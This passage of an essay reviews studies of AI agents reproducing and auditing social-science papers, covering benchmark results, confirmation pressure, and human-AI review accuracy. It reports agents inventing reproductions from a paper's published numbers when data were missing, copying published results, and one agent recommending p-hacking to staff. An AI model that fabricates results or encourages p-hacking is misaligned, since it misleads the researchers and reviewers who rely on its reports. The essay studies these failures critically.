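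Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or a file path worked only on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed every such problem. It also got 94.4% of the Stata tasks right.

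These figures aren't directly comparable with the AI-led teams' 37%, because the papers and scoring differ. Both studies used results that people had already reproduced, so broken research materials didn't lower either set of numbers. Both models are also several versions behind today's best, so the 37% is very weak evidence of what an agent can do now.

An agent can score higher because it recognises the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues also ran Claude Code and Codex on 28 social-science papers from CORE-Bench, an older test. In 2024, the best agent passed the test's hardest level only 19% of the time. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without that information, Claude Code scored 88.9% on tasks and Codex 76.5%.

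Agents can also rebuild an analysis without its code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from each of 48 papers in economics and political science. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as the original, and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Most discrepancies came from papers that didn't fully describe their methods. The researchers withheld the published results because agents in early versions of the experiment had often copied them.

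### Agreement with a paper isn't accuracy

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with human analysts on 82 published studies. The analysts, part of a project with 507 analysts, had already reanalysed the original data. Claude received each paper, its main claim and the data, and wrote its own analysis.

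The model reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 95% of the studies, compared with 83% for the human analysts. Its effect size was also very close to the original more often, in 40% of studies versus 28%. Under a looser standard of closeness, the two were nearly level, at 65% and 66%.

These figures don't show that the model was more accurate. An analyst who always agreed with the paper would score 100%, even if some of the findings were false. The human analysts could choose their own defensible methods, while the model had instructions to test the paper's claim using the paper itself. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. If the original results are right, the model did better, but if many of them are wrong, some of its agreement repeats their mistakes. Holtdirk and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, not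 a test of performance.

Disagreement is hard to interpret too. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that replicated claims from a number of papers. Faraday also failed in several cases where the paper expresses confidence that the original work was rigorous and honestly reported. The paper doesn't treat any of Faraday's failures as evidence against the study it tried to replicate.

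### When the right answer is that nobody can tell

A good checker also has to recognise when it can't check something. SocSci-Repro-Bench includes ten tasks that lack the necessary data or code, so the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced. Alizadeh and colleagues ran these tasks without the published paper, with the paper, and with both the paper and a confirmatory prompt, which told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones.

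| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70% | 60% |

When the agents went wrong, they tended to use numbers from the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy under the confirmatory prompt to the pressure to confirm. That explanation fits Codex, whose accuracy fell by 30 points when they added the prompt, but not Claude Code, whose accuracy fell as soon as it could read the paper and was slightly higher with the prompt. Each percentage comes from only 30 attempts, so small differences mean little.

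On the full set of tasks, the paper and the prompt made both agents look better. Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, mainly because it stopped giving up. A journal that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the setup in which the agents were most likely to invent a reproduction. If 40 of 100 submitted results lacked the data needed to check them, an agent that invented numbers for 37% of those would approve about 15 of them.

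Confirmatory wording doesn't always have this effect. Holtdirk and colleagues compared a prompt asking for supporting evidence with one asking for a sceptical test, and the share of effect sizes very close to the original differed by only four percentage points. They forbade the model to reuse the paper's statistics and required it to compute everything from the data.

### Why a person and a model can do worse together

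*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, according to Sankaran and Banerjee's *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026). They also note important differences between tasks. The pooled experiments predate current models, but the reason for the result still applies.

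Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. A person reviews its answers, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share r of the right ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

If a model is right with probability a, and a reviewer corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers but makes a fraction r of its right answers wrong, their combined accuracy is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c. This is higher than the model's own accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ar. When the model is right 80% of the time, c must be more than four times r. When it is right 95% of the time, c must be more than 19 times r. A reviewer who improves a weak model's work can therefore make a strong model's work worse, even if c and r stay the same.

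Over-reliance on a model means accepting its wrong answers, which lowers c, while too little trust means rejecting its right ones, which raises r. Telling people to be more sceptical may not help, because they may reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. They need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations don't always help people check a model's answer. Sankaran and Banerjee cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, and other research in which they reduced over-reliance by making the answer easier to verify. An audit agent that points to a line of code gives the reviewer something to check. Groups may also rely on AI more sensibly if a model argues against the AI's advice or if they ask a colleague for a second opinion.

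People also need time to check. Sankaran and Banerjee gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output, modified five and rejected none, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may have made some of those decisions privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record them, so the log doesn't show that those outputs went unchecked. But two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one decided not to use AI to design its experiment. The study had no group without AI and didn't score the papers' quality, so it suggests a problem but can't show how large it is.

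A model can also help people get the result they want, even if it is false. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a product. In some sessions, experimenters wanted a positive result and the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable readings, which made a false finding more likely. The developers now audit completed sessions for such requests and suggestions.

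### What could reconcile the results

Teams with AI found fewer major errors than human-only teams in Brodeur's trial, but reviewers with AI found many more planted errors than those without it in Queen's experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

ChatGPT in 2024 worked from uploaded files and could process only part of a large project, while the audit agent could search a whole project for the evidence behind a claim. The AI-assisted teams had the same materials as the human-only teams, so any benefit had to come from ChatGPT itself, whereas the reviewers with the audit agent also had the trace.

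The people without AI also had very different amounts of time. A human-only team of about three had seven hours, or up to about 20 person-hours, to examine one article. Each of Queen's reviewers had one hour to examine a paper and a large amount of code written by an agent. AI can help more when people can't read everything themselves. The difference in time may be the most important one for future research, since agents produce code much faster than people can read it.

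The tasks required different skills. Queen's planted errors contradicted the records, so a reviewer could find them by comparing the paper with the files. The errors in Brodeur's trial were real mistakes in human-written code, and finding some of them required understanding what the analysis was supposed to do. AI-assisted teams found as many data preparation errors as human-only teams did. They found fewer regression and transcription errors, though neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

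Experience with AI may also have mattered. In Brodeur's trial, AI-assisted teams with extensive AI experience seemed to find errors faster than human-only teams, but there were too few such teams to be sure. Queen's reviewers were machine-learning researchers, who were probably more used to agents than the average social scientist in 2024.

The division of labour also varied. AI-led teams handed whole stages to the model and couldn't inspect the result, while AI-assisted teams handed over small jobs. Reviewers with the audit agent used it to search and decided for themselves what to report. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of a clothing retailer. It suggests that the division of labour matters even when everyone has the same tool. When pairs talked through a task and then had an AI assistant draft a document from the transcript,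 the documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale. Differences in timing and dropout make the cause uncertain.

Neither study tested these explanations separately. A stronger tool, a trace and a shortage of time all favoured AI in Queen's experiment, so any one of them could explain much of the result.

### The missing comparison for new research

All of these experiments start from someone else's claim or from a task with a known answer. A search of recent preprints found no study comparing the false discovery rates of human-only teams and teams using AI for new findings. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with human gates covered complete new studies but had no human-only arm.

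Research on "human–AI teams" in general only partly fills this gap, because many of the teams studied include only one person. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of that literature, counts 27 papers in which one person worked with one AI and 23 in which several people worked together. Studies of one person can measure over-reliance, but they can't show whether colleagues catch each other's mistakes or all accept the same wrong answer from a shared model.

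The closest comparison of new research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), sets only two papers by agents beside the papers that human researchers wrote on the same topics. The human reviewers read the agents' code and the record of their model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early is also a failure. An agent that does this reports fewer false discoveries but may also miss true ones, and two papers are too few to estimate how often either error occurs.

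A direct comparison would need questions whose answers only the organisers know, such as simulated datasets with and without real effects. It would also need about 270 accepted findings from each kind of team to distinguish a false discovery rate of 36% from one of 25% with 80% power. In the worked example, 125 of every 1,000 hypotheses lead to an accepted finding, so each kind of team would have to test more than 2,000 hypotheses. Agents could do that easily, but if human-only teams needed a day for each hypothesis, they would take more than 2,000 team-days, compared with 33 in Brodeur's trial.
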